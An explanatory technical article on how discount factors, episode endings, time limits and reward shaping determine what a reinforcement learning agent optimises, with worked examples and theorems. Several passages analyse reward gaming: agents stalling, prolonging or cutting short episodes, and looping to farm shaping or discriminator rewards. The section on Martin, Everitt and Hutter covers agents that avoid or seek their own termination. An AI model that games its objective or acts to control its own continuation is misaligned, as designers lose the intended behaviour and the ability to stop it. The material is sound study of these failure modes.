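# How discounting, time limits and episode endings shape what a reinforcement learner optimises

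## What a reinforcement learner's goal contains besides its rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a high score. Everything the agent acts on is its *environment*. At each step the agent receives a number called a *reward*, and these rewards add up to its score. A chess program might get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss; a walking robot might get a small reward at each step for moving forward. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe this set-up in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* and propose what they call the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of rewards over time.

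To define the "sum" of rewards that an agent maximises, someone has to decide before training how much a late reward counts relative to an early one, how many steps the total covers, and what the total includes after the game is over. The agent's goal then depends on these settings as well as on the rewards.

### A grid with 25 cells

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each possible next state and reward, given the present state and action. Sutton and Barto illustrate it with a five-by-five grid in which each cell is a state. The agent can move north, south, east or west. A move that would take it off the grid leaves it where it is and brings a reward of −1, and other moves bring 0. Two cells in the top row, A and B, are exceptions. Any action from A brings +10 and moves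 the agent to A′, four cells down. Any action from B brings +5 and moves the agent to B′, two cells down.

The grid has the Markov property, which means the current state contains everything needed to predict what follows each action. The agent's route to a cell doesn't affect what happens next. To give a task this property, the designer has to include in the state anything about the past that affects the future, as well as the time left before any deadline.

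A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of choosing each action. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, with each reward's weight multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, for every step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The agent tries to maximise this quantity in expectation. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following the policy, and the value function gives this value for every state. For a policy that picks directions at random, with γ = 0.9, Sutton and Barto's chapter gives values of 8.8 for A and 5.3 for B. A's value is lower than its immediate reward of +10 because A′ lies on the edge, where the agent keeps bumping into the wall. B's value is higher than its immediate reward of +5 because an agent at B′ has a fair chance of reaching A or B.

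These values satisfy the Bellman equation, under which a state's value equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. A′ has a value of −1.3, so the value of A is 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), or 8.8. The centre cell's four neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.4, which average 0.75. Multiplying that average by 0.9 gives the centre's value of 0.7, after rounding.

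A learner that does not know the probabilities cannot solve these equations and has to estimate values from experience. It can play each run to the end, record the full return and average over many attempts. Or it can use bootstrapping, where after a single step it adds the reward just received to γ times its current estimate for the next state, and moves its estimate for the previous state towards that total. Bootstrapping is quick because the learner can update its estimates before the run ends. But it uses a single estimate in place of all later rewards, so someone has to decide what value to use when a run stops.

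### Three ways to add up the same rewards

Suppose the agent walks a fixed loop. It acts in A, lands on A′, and takes four steps north back to A, so it earns 10 every five steps. Three common objectives give this behaviour quite different scores.

| Objective | What the agent maximises, in expectation | Score of the loop, starting at A |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted infinite sum | R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … without end | 24.4 at γ = 0.9; about 204 at γ = 0.99 |
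| Sum over T steps | R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T | 20 for T = 10 |
| Average reward per step | (R₁ + … + R_T) / T, as T grows without limit | 2 |

The table leaves out the plain sum of rewards over endless steps because it cannot rank policies. The loops through A and B both earn an infinite total, even though B's earns only 5 every three steps. This problem led Ronald Howard to examine the average reward in 1960 and David Blackwell to take up the discounted sum in 1962, according to *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021).

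The sum of rewards over T steps suits tasks with a natural time limit. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues note in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that γ can be 1 in this case, because a finite sum cannot diverge, although in practice people often keep it lower to favour early rewards. Rewards after step T don't count, so the best action generally depends on how much time is left. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of a basketball shot from beyond half court, which is the right choice only in the final seconds. An agent with this objective therefore needs the remaining time in its state for the Markov property to hold.

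Average reward suits continuing tasks, which never end. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) give the examples of routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's stock and controlling the temperature of a data centre. They define the average by weighting the expected reward in each state by the share of time the agent spends there. This average needs no discount factor. Events that happen only finitely often don't affect it, so an agent could hit the wall twenty times on its way to A and still average 2.

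### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

With γ = 0 the agent is myopic and maximises only the next reward. At larger values, a small increase in γ can greatly increase the weight of distant rewards. A reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37, when γ is 0.99, but only about 0.00003 when γ is 0.9. At the lower value, the reward would have to be tens of thousands of times larger than an immediate one to contribute as much.

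The usual summary of this reach is the effective horizon, roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, which is also the sum of all the weights and so the return from a constant reward of 1 for ever. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, though. The game-theory paper *Constant payoff in zero-sum stochastic games* (2018) measures how much of a game is over by the share of the total weight already spent. By that measure, an agent with γ = 0.99 is only about 63% of the way through after 100 steps. By a bound in Dewanto and Gallagher, an agent has to look 44 steps ahead at γ = 0.9 and 459 steps ahead at γ = 0.99 to be sure that the part of the return it ignores is at most 1% of the largest possible return.

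An exercise in Sutton and Barto's chapter shows how discounting can make speed part of a robot's goal without any change to the reward function. The robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times. With no discounting, it shows no improvement. Every run that ends in escape has a return of 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, so escaping faster doesn't increase the return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an escape on the tenth step is worth 0.39 and one on the twentieth is worth 0.14.

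### Impatience or survival

One of the two standard ways to interpret γ is as a preference for early reward. Dewanto and Gallagher connect this with people's preference for having something now rather than later, and with money, where (1−γ)/γ acts as an interest rate. That rate is about 1% per step at γ = 0.99 and about 11% at γ = 0.9.

The discount factor γ can also be read as a probability of survival. On this reading, every reward counts in full, but the process stops after each step with probability 1−γ. The agent is certain to receive the first reward, but it receives the second with probability γ and the third with probability γ², because the process must survive one more step each time. The expected undiscounted sum is therefore R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, which is the discounted return. The effective horizon is the expected number of steps before the process stops.

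This second interpretation goes back to game theory. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced games in which two opponents move through a set of states and their choices affect both the payoff and the next state. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Stochastic game* explains that every step of such a game has some chance of ending play whatever the players do, so play ends with probability 1 and the expected payoff is finite. These games are closely related to reinforcement learning. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* points out that a game that never ends reduces to a Markov decision process if one of the two players is a dummy.

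The two interpretations lead to the same best policy, but they imply different things about the world, and the survival interpretation can be false. A single γ implies the same risk of stopping in every state and after every action. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) credits Shapley with having already noted the more general case, in which the risk depends on the state and on what the players do. Dewanto and Gallagher intend the single γ for stops outside the agent's control, such as an engine failure or a person shutting down a robot, and warn that it may be inaccurate where the agent's conduct affects the risk. For example, a single γ cannot represent people switching off reckless robots sooner than careful ones.

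Often neither interpretation describes anything real. Dewanto and Gallagher call γ artificial when the environment contains no inflation, impatience or risk of stopping for it to represent. An artificial γ is part of the solution method, where it keeps sums finite and calculations stable. Naik and colleagues show that it can still affect the goal. Common algorithms such as Q-learning estimate each action's discounted return and pick the action with the highest estimate, so changing γ changes the problem they solve, whatever the designer intended.

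### Ending an episode and interrupting one

An episodic task consists of separate runs, such as games of chess or trips through a maze. Each run ends in a terminal state, such as checkmate or the maze's exit, after which rewards normally count as zero.

Runs can also stop for reasons outside the task, which is called truncation. An engineer who trains a robot to walk may reset the simulation every thousand steps so that the robot meets a greater variety of situations, even though walking has no set end. If the task is instead to get as far as possible in a thousand steps, the time limit is part of the task, so reaching it is a true ending.

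Pardo and colleagues distinguish terminal states from truncations by how the learner should bootstrap. At a terminal state, it should update towards the last reward alone, since nothing follows. At a truncation, it should add to that reward γ times the estimated value of the state in which the run stopped, because the task would have continued from there. They say that confusing the two is a common mistake that replaces an open-ended goal with a T-step goal.

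Adding an absorbing state lets one formula for the return cover both runs that end and runs that do not. Every finished episode moves to this state, which leads only to itself and gives zero reward. In Sutton and Barto's example, a run with three rewards of +1 followed by termination becomes the infinite sequence +1, +1, +1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Its return is 3 without discounting and 2.71 at γ = 0.9, the same as for the finite run.

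Assigning zero reward to every step after an episode ends is a choice about the goal. It sets the value of the time after the end relative to continuing, so ending early is worse for an agent that receives a bonus at every step and better for one that receives a penalty. The reward need not be zero. *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (2010) gives each ordinary state an absorbing twin with the same reward, so a game that stops in a state keeps producing that state's reward forever. The consequences also depend on the objective. Under average reward, as Dewanto and Gallagher observe, an absorbing state with zero reward gives every policy that ends there an average of exactly zero, so the objective no longer distinguishes good episodes from bad ones.

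Pole-balancing, in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright, shows how rewards and endings have to fit each other. Sutton and Barto's chapter formulates it in two ways. In the episodic version, the reward is +1 for every step without a fall, and the undiscounted return is the number of steps the pole stays up. In the continuing version, the reward is −1 at each fall and 0 otherwise, and discounting makes later falls count less. Both versions favour keeping the pole up as long as possible, but a person who saw only the two reward functions could hardly tell that they describe the same aim.

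These settings are hidden in the sense that they are often defined outside the reward function. The discount factor is typically set in the learning algorithm's configuration file. A time limit may be set in a wrapper, a layer of code around the simulated environment that counts steps and forces a reset. Pardo and colleagues found that 19 simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of environments, come with default time limits (1,000 steps in most cases, 50 in one). A standard agent treats these limits as genuine endings.

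### What could show that the settings matter

In a small environment, a worked calculation can prove that a different γ or a different ending makes another policy best, but it doesn't show how often that happens in the environments people use. Theorems cover whole classes of environments, though most concern optimal policies, which an actual learning algorithm may never reach. Axiomatic arguments show that anyone who accepts certain conditions on how to value rewards over time must weight those rewards in a certain way, but people may reject the conditions.

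Determining what training produces requires experiments that change one setting and hold the rest fixed. Researchers have run such experiments on simulated agents, agents that learn from human trainers, and language models, but results from one group do not automatically carry over to the others. Other reports describe single cases in which an agent stalled, or ended or prolonged its own episode. Such a report can show that the behaviour occurs, but it seldom shows how common the behaviour is or whether the discount, the time limit or the reward itself caused it.

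## Worked examples in which the discount or the ending reverses the best behaviour

### One point now or two points later

Naik and colleagues illustrate the effect of the discount factor using a continuing task with a single decision. In state 0, the agent can go left for an immediate reward of +1 or right for a reward of +2 after five time steps. Every other state has only one action, and the agent keeps returning to state 0.

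Suppose each route takes five steps to return to state 0. A trip to the left earns 1 on its first step and nothing on the other four. A trip to the right earns nothing on the first four steps and 2 on the fifth. The fifth reward in a return has a weight of γ⁴, so going right is better when

2γ⁴ > 1, or γ > (1/2)^(1/4) ≈ 0.841.

Repeating the trip forever multiplies both sides by 1/(1−γ⁵), so the comparison does not change. If the +2 instead arrives five steps later than the +1 would have, its weight is γ⁵ and the threshold rises to about 0.871. In the guest lecture *Demystifying Discounting*, Naik (2024) gives left as the best policy at γ = 0 and right at γ = 0.9, which is consistent with either way of counting.

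The threshold also depends on how soon the agent can choose again. If the left route took three steps and the right route five, going right would be better only above γ ≈ 0.94. If the left route took one or two steps, going left would be better at every γ below 1, because the agent could collect its +1 more often. Naik and colleagues recommend maximising average reward instead of discounting. With equal routes, going right is better by that measure (0.4 per step against 0.2).

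Waiting d steps for a reward m times as large is worthwhile only if γ is above (1/m)^(1/d). To wait 100 steps for a doubled reward, an agent needs a γ above 0.993, or an effective horizon of about 145 steps. An agent with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, the same as the delay, but it still takes the smaller reward because it values the later one at 0.73 times as much.

### Adding the same amount to every reward

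A designer may want to add a constant k to every reward, perhaps to make them all positive. In an episode of N steps, this adds

k + γk + … + γ^(N−1)k = k(1−γ^N)/(1−γ)

to the return, or kN if there is no discounting. Since N can depend on chance, the change in a policy's expected return is k·E[(1−γ^N)/(1−γ)], where E stands for the average over all the ways an episode can go.

If all episodes have the same length N, adding a constant k to every reward changes the return by the same amount for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. The same holds for a discounted task that never ends, where every policy gains k/(1−γ). But if the agent can influence N, a positive k rewards long episodes and a negative k rewards short ones, regardless of what the agent achieves in them.

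With discounting, a policy's gain depends on more than its average episode length. If γ = 0.9 and k = 1, a policy whose episodes always last 10 steps gains 6.5. A policy whose episodes last either 1 step or 19 steps, with equal probability, has the same average length but gains only 4.8 on average, because the extra steps in the 19-step episodes come late and are discounted heavily.

All of this happens because the agent stops receiving the constant when the episode ends. If the absorbing state also gave a reward of k on every step, each episode would gain k/(1−γ) regardless of its length. A designer can get the same result by adding a further kγ/(1−γ) to the last reward of the episode. For k = 1 and γ = 0.99, this addition is 99. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number needs no such correction, since it multiplies every return by that number too.

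### Jumping into the pit

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes, a penalty the designer added to make it hurry. Reaching a goal 20 steps away earns it 10 points, entering a pit one step away loses it 5, and either one ends the episode. Without discounting, the robot scores −20 + 10 = −10 by going to the goal and −1 − 5 = −6 by entering the pit, so the best policy is to enter the pit.

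The step charge causes this result. Adding k to every reward raises the return from the goal by 20k but the return from the pit by only k, so the goal is better when k is above 4/19, or about 0.21. With k = 0.25, which reduces the charge to 0.75 per step, the goal is worth −5 and the pit −5.75, so the optimal robot walks to the goal. With a charge of 0.80 per step, it still jumps into the pit.

The discount factor matters here as well, and a shorter horizon favours the goal.

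| Discount factor | Return from the goal | Return from the pit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −4.80 | −6 | Goal |
| 0.9 | −7.43 | −6 | Pit |
| 0.99 | −9.95 | −6 | Pit |
| 1 | −10 | −6 | Pit |

The best choice changes at γ ≈ 0.852. At γ = 0.8, walking to the goal is better mainly because most of the step penalties are too far ahead to count for much. The prize at the goal adds only 0.14 to the return. Even walking for ever would give a total discounted penalty of only 1/(1−0.8) = 5, which is less than the penalty for the pit.

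### Waiting instead of finishing

Now suppose that every step of waiting pays 0.5 and that the agent can leave whenever it likes for a final reward of 10. Waiting for ever is worth W = 0.5/(1−γ). Waiting n steps and then leaving is worth

0.5(1−γⁿ)/(1−γ) + 10γⁿ = W + γⁿ(10 − W).

If W, the value of waiting for ever, is below 10, the return from waiting n steps and then leaving is highest at n = 0, so the agent should leave at once. If W is above 10, the return keeps rising with n, so the agent should never leave. The best policy changes at γ = 0.95. W is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. For a fixed γ, waiting a while and then leaving never beats both leaving at once and waiting for ever.

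If the task lasts at most 100 steps and there is no discounting, the best policy is to wait for 99 steps and leave on the last, for a total reward of 59.5. So an optimal agent may leave immediately, on the last step or never, even when the rewards for waiting and leaving stay the same.

A similar problem can arise even when nobody intends to reward the agent for waiting. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examine adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert, in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. A second program, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent earns more reward for steps that the discriminator rates as more expert-like. One common formula for this reward is never negative, while everything after the episode ends implicitly counts as zero. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid ending the episode,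 even if the expert went straight to the end.

Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal, but the agent can also go back from the second state to the first. The discriminator gives a reward of about 0.30 for the first move, 0.48 for the move to the goal, and roughly zero for going back, which the expert never does. At γ = 0.99, which they call a standard value, copying the expert gives a discounted return of 0.77. Going back once before finishing gives 1.06, and going back and forth forever gives about 15. With these rewards, the detour gives a higher return than copying the expert at any γ above about 0.73.

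The opposite formula gives only negative rewards, so it favours ending the episode early even where the expert stayed alive as long as possible. Kostrikov and colleagues propose learning a reward for the absorbing state too, so that the time after the end no longer counts as zero by default. If that reward is r, the last step of an episode gains γr/(1−γ), the same correction as for a constant added to every reward. Their calculation holds the discriminator fixed, but in training it changes along with the agent. Even so, they report that trained agents often end episodes early when the rewards start out mostly negative.

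### Putting off a penalty

Suppose an episode must end with a penalty of 10, and all other rewards are zero. If it ends on step N, the return is −10γ^(N−1). At γ = 0.9 this is −10 on the first step, −3.9 on the tenth and −0.06 on the fiftieth. Delaying the penalty shrinks its discounted value, so the best policy is to stall for as long as possible. Without discounting, the return is −10 whenever the episode ends, so the agent gains nothing by stalling.

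An optimal agent will even accept a penalty to delay a bad ending. Ending now gives −10. Accepting a penalty of c to end one step later gives −c − 10γ, which is better if c is less than 10(1−γ). An agent with γ = 0.9 should therefore accept a penalty of up to 1 point per step, while an agent with γ = 0.99 should accept no more than 0.1. A higher γ gives the agent more reason to stay in the waiting example but less reason here, so an observer can't tell from lingering alone whether an agent's horizon is too long or too short.

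### When death counts as zero

In all these examples, the future after the episode ends is worth exactly zero, so an agent that can end the episode without penalty should do so when every alternative is worth less than zero. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this for idealised agents that choose the best action given their entire history of actions and observations.

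Martin and colleagues define death in terms of the agent's model of the environment. For each action, the model gives the probability of every possible next observation and reward. Ordinarily these probabilities add up to 1. Martin and colleagues allow them to add up to less, which makes the model a *semimeasure*, and they interpret the shortfall as the probability of dying. If an action leads to one observation with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.3, the remaining 0.1 is the probability that the agent observes nothing and so can't act again.

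This definition assigns no reward to death, but Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has the same value in such an environment as in one where death is an absorbing state with a reward of zero on every step. The values are equal because a future that does not occur adds nothing to the expected sum of rewards. The researchers conclude that an agent can take death into account without representing it explicitly.

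Two further theorems apply to an agent that knows its environment. The agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death if all rewards are zero or positive, and takes such an action, if one is available, when all rewards are negative. Changing the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] is therefore enough to make a self-preserving agent seek death. For example, if an agent receives 0.6 on every step at γ = 0.9, living is worth 6 and dying is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward reduces the value of living to −4, while dying is still worth 0.

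The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The agent knows the true probabilities and maximises its expected return exactly.
- Rewards are bounded, and they are either all non-negative or all negative.
- The action in question causes death immediately and with certainty.
- At least one other action has a value different from zero.
- The designer has not added an explicit death state with a reward of its own.

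When an action might kill the agent but is not certain to, a positive reward range does not guarantee that the best policy avoids it. At γ = 0.9, an action that safely pays 0.05 on every step is worth 0.5 in total. If another action kills the agent half the time and pays 1 the other half, repeating it is worth about 0.91. The best policy therefore runs a 50% risk of death at every step, even though all the rewards are non-negative. When some rewards are positive and others negative, neither theorem applies, and the best behaviour depends on whether the best alternative to dying is worth more than zero.

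Martin and colleagues also consider AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly. AIXI does not know its environment and starts by giving some probability to every environment a computer could simulate. They prove that as AIXI survives, its estimate of the probability of death on its actual course of action goes to zero, even if the true probability does not. This happens because AIXI can observe only its own survival. Suppose an agent starts by giving equal probability to a safe world and to a world that kills it with probability 1% on each step. After surviving 100 steps, it gives the dangerous world a probability of 27%, and after 500 steps, less than 1%. AIXI can still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal.

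This last result does not apply directly to ordinary episodic training, because a program that restarts after each failure can learn from the failed run which action ended the episode. The comparison with zero still applies whenever the learning algorithm assigns zero value to the time after an episode ends.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that an agent trying to destroy itself would be a safety risk in itself. The theorems don't rule out this risk, because they cover only whether the agent takes a fatal action, not what else the action does to the world.

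### Hints that cancel out, except at the end

Designers often add extra rewards as hints, a practice called reward shaping. An agent rewarded only at a distant goal may wander for a long time before finding it, so a designer might give it a point whenever it moves closer. But the agent can then step back and forth to collect the point repeatedly. Grześ (2017) recounts in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that early researchers found that agents revisited rewarded areas when leaving them carried no penalty.

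Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent usually earns a bonus for moving to a better state and loses it for moving back. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that no other form of added reward is guaranteed to do this without some knowledge of the environment. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, later characterised all the changes to a reward function that preserve its optimal policies.

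The proof depends on the hints cancelling out when they are added up. Over two steps, from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, they come to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The middle state's potential cancels out. Over N steps the total is γ^NΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't change Φ(s₀), because it doesn't choose where it starts. In a discounted task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded. But in an episode that stops at s_N, that term remains, and the agent's actions can affect both where and when the episode stops.

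Grześ gives a counterexample in which an agent chooses between two terminal states, starting from a state with a potential of zero. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With the hints, the two choices are worth:

- First terminal state: 0 + 1,000γ
- Second terminal state: 100 + 10γ

The first is worth more whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, although it earns no reward in the original task. At γ = 0.9 the agent would choose it, because its value is 900 and the other's is 109.

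The remedy is to set the potential to zero in every state where an episode ends. The hints then total −Φ(s₀) for every episode, which restores the original ranking. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the hint on the last move to zero instead. He points out that this fails because the total still includes the potential of the state just before the end, which can also differ between routes.

A single terminal state does not remove the problem if γ is below 1. If its potential is −10, for example, the hints add a final term of −10γ^N to the return of an episode that lasts N steps. This penalty shrinks as N grows, so the agent has a reason to stall.

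The same reasoning applies when a designer adds a constant c to every reward. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is equivalent to giving every state the potential c/(γ−1), since the shaping reward F is then (γ−1) × c/(γ−1) = c. This is harmless while the episode continues, but the potential has to be zero at the end, so the amount added to the last reward should be c/(1−γ) instead of c. Adding only c to the last reward can change the optimal policy. Müller and Kudenko note that earlier work by Sun and colleagues on shifting rewards missed this condition.

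Grześ, like Müller and Kudenko, says that the potential should be zero at the state where a time limit stops a training run. That is correct if the learner treats the time limit as a true ending and counts nothing after it. But if the learner bootstraps from the last state, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for truncations, its estimate for that state already has Φ subtracted from it. The hint on the last move must then use that state's normal potential so that the two cancel. Setting the potential to zero would bring back the error that the rule is meant to prevent.

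### From the best policy to a trained agent

These calculations give the best policy, but a learning algorithm may not find it. In the waiting example, an agent that has never tried the exit has not observed the reward of 10 for leaving, so it may wait for ever at γ = 0.9, even though leaving is better.

Shaping can lead two learners with the same optimum to different results. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping rewards affect learning in the same way as starting the agent with different estimates of how much each action is worth. The shaping rewards change which actions look good at first, and so which ones the agent tries.

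Müller and Kudenko tested how much these starting estimates matter on a 25-by-25 grid, where the agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one. They used the true value of each state as its potential, which is about the best hint a designer could give. The optimal policy was the same for every starting value, but with all the estimates starting at −1 or at 1, the agent had still not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. With estimates starting at 0, it learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable. Starting them at 0.01 solved that problem.

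Adding a constant to every reward in a continuing task can likewise hinder learning, even though it can't change the best policy. In an example from Naik's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward* (2024), an agent cycles through three states for ever and earns 3 once per lap. At γ = 0.99, the states have values of about 99, 100 and 101. Almost all of each value is a common offset that doesn't help distinguish the states, and adding 10 to every reward would raise that offset from 100 to 1,100. Naik reports that standard discounted algorithms perform significantly better when they subtract a running estimate of the average reward from each reward.

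Because training does not always find the optimal policy, it is also hard to infer the cause of an agent's behaviour. An agent that never leaves may be following the optimal policy for its discount factor, or it may have failed to discover the exit. To help separate these explanations, an experimenter could train one group of agents at γ = 0.93 and another at γ = 0.97, on either side of the calculated threshold of 0.95 at which waiting becomes optimal. If only the second group waits, the discount factor is a likely cause. If both groups wait, the experimenter should first check whether the agents in the first group ever tried to leave.

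## Theorems on discounted and average reward

The worked examples compared a few policies at a time and found the discount factor γ at which one becomes better than another. The theorems below, about Markov decision processes, cover all such comparisons at once and show how they change as γ approaches 1. Unless stated otherwise, they assume finitely many states and actions, and policies that depend only on the current state.

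### Long-run rate and early surplus

When γ is close to 1, a policy's discounted value from a state s is

v(s) = g/(1−γ) + h(s) + terms that vanish as γ → 1.

Here g is the policy's average reward per step, also called its long-run rate. The *bias* h(s) is the policy's reward minus g, summed over all steps after starting in s. Dewanto and Gallagher trace this form of the expansion to Blackwell's 1962 paper.

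The loop through A in the five-by-five grid illustrates both terms. It earns 10 every five steps, so g is 2. For an agent that starts at A, the total reward after one step is 8 more than it would be at a steady 2 per step. This surplus then falls to 6, 4, 2 and 0, and the pattern repeats. When the surplus cycles like this, the bias is its average, here 4. At γ = 0.99 the first two terms give 200 + 4 = 204, and the exact value is 204.04. At γ = 0.9 they give 24, and the exact value is 24.4. An agent that starts at A′ must take four steps before it can earn anything, so its bias is −4 and its value at γ = 0.99 is 196.

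As γ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit while the bias stays the same. A policy with a higher rate therefore beats one with a lower rate once γ is close enough to 1, however badly it starts. The bias then matters only between policies with equal rates.

Two policies can have the same bias as well as the same rate. Suppose one policy earns 2 on its first step, another earns 1 on each of its first two steps, and both earn nothing afterwards. Both have a rate of 0 and a bias of 2. Their discounted values are 2 and 1 + γ, so the first policy is better at every γ below 1. The difference, 1 − γ, comes from the terms that vanish as γ approaches 1.

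In 1969 the operations researcher Arthur Veinott turned this into a series of increasingly strict criteria. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) describes the comparison as lexicographic. It ranks policies by rate, breaks ties by bias, and breaks any remaining ties by the next coefficient in the expansion, and so on. In a problem with n states, the comparison never needs more than n coefficients, counting the rate as the first.

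### Policies that stay optimal as γ rises

A Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal for every discount factor from some value up to 1. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has at least one. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines a proof that needs little more than school algebra.

A policy's values solve a set of linear Bellman equations, one for each state, so each value is a ratio of polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values from the same state is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ. Since there are finitely many states and finitely many deterministic policies, there is a point below 1 after which the order of any two of these policies' values from a given state no longer changes. A policy that is optimal at some γ beyond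 that point stays optimal at every higher γ below 1.

Below that point, raising γ can make an agent switch back and forth. In an example by Grand-Clément and Petrik, an agent chooses once among three actions:

| Action | Discounted value | Where it is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | γ up to 1/4, and from 1/2 upwards |
| Second | 6γ − 8γ² | γ from 1/4 to 1/2 |
| Third | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² | Only at γ = 3/4, where it ties with the first |

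A learner that makes the same choice at γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.6 may choose differently at γ = 0.4. Grand-Clément and Petrik also prove that, given enough states, the ranking of two policies can reverse any number of times, at any chosen discount factors.

The first action is the only Blackwell-optimal one, and it is optimal from γ = 1/2 upwards. But because of the tie at γ = 3/4, a program that solves the problem at that value could return the third action, which is worse at every other γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the smallest value above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. In this example it is 3/4. Dewanto and Gallagher use the same symbol for the value from which a given Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal, which here is 1/2. In the two-choice problem with five-step routes, both values are about 0.841.

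### How close to 1 is close enough

Suppose an agent earns 2 per step by staying where it is. It can also spend one unpaid step moving to a place that pays 2 + θ per step for ever, where θ is a small positive number. Moving is better when γ(2 + θ) > 2, or

γ > 2/(2 + θ).

With θ = 0.1 the threshold is 0.952, an effective horizon of 21 steps. With θ = 0.01 it is 0.995, or 201 steps, and with θ = 0.001 it is 0.9995, or 2,001 steps. The threshold approaches 1 as θ shrinks, so any γ a designer fixes in advance will be too low for some small enough θ. But when θ is zero, staying is better at every γ below 1, and the threshold drops to 0. This example simplifies one in *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025), which notes that such jumps make the threshold hard to use when an agent has only noisy estimates of its environment.

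The Blackwell discount factor can be bounded if the problem's numbers cannot differ by arbitrarily small amounts. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a bound for problems in which all rewards and probabilities are fractions with a known common denominator, but it is very conservative. For a problem with three states, no randomness and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the bound is about 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds to 1.

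For the same three-state problem, a later formula by Gaubert and colleagues gives 1 − 1/480, or about 0.998. The horizon it requires still grows quickly with the number of states. For the 25-cell grid, where rewards go up to 10, the formula guarantees a Blackwell-optimal policy only at an effective horizon of about 3 × 10¹⁶ steps. If the agent needs only the best average reward, an older bound by Zwick and Paterson shows that 1.25 million steps are enough. Both figures cover the worst problem of that size, so the grid itself may need a far shorter horizon.

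However, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, review examples with random transitions in which the effective horizon has to grow in proportion to 2^(n/3), so it doubles with every three states added. The paper gets tighter bounds than earlier work by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. These bounds still require limits on the size of the rewards and the denominators of the probabilities, since earlier work had shown that no bound exists without them.

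A designer could choose an extremely high γ to be safe, but this has drawbacks. According to Gaubert and colleagues, the number of samples that some learning methods need grows roughly as 1/(1−γ)³, so going from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by about a thousand. Dewanto and Gallagher add that when γ is very close to 1, g/(1−γ) is so large that a computer rounds away the small later terms, and the program may then fail to separate policies that tie on rate and bias.

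### The case against discounting in continuing tasks

Naik and colleagues object that γ is hard to choose, and they also argue that discounting does not define a goal for an agent that runs forever and cannot represent every policy.

A table with one entry per state can represent any policy. A task with millions of states usually requires *function approximation*, in which a smaller set of adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, determines what the agent does in every state. The agent often cannot represent the best policy this way, so it has to look for the best policy it can represent.

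A policy is usually considered optimal under discounting if its value is at least as high as every other policy's in every state. This comparison gives only a partial order, because one policy may be better than another from some states and worse from others. Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that, with a full table, some policy is still best from all states at once. Such a policy may not exist when the set of policies is restricted.

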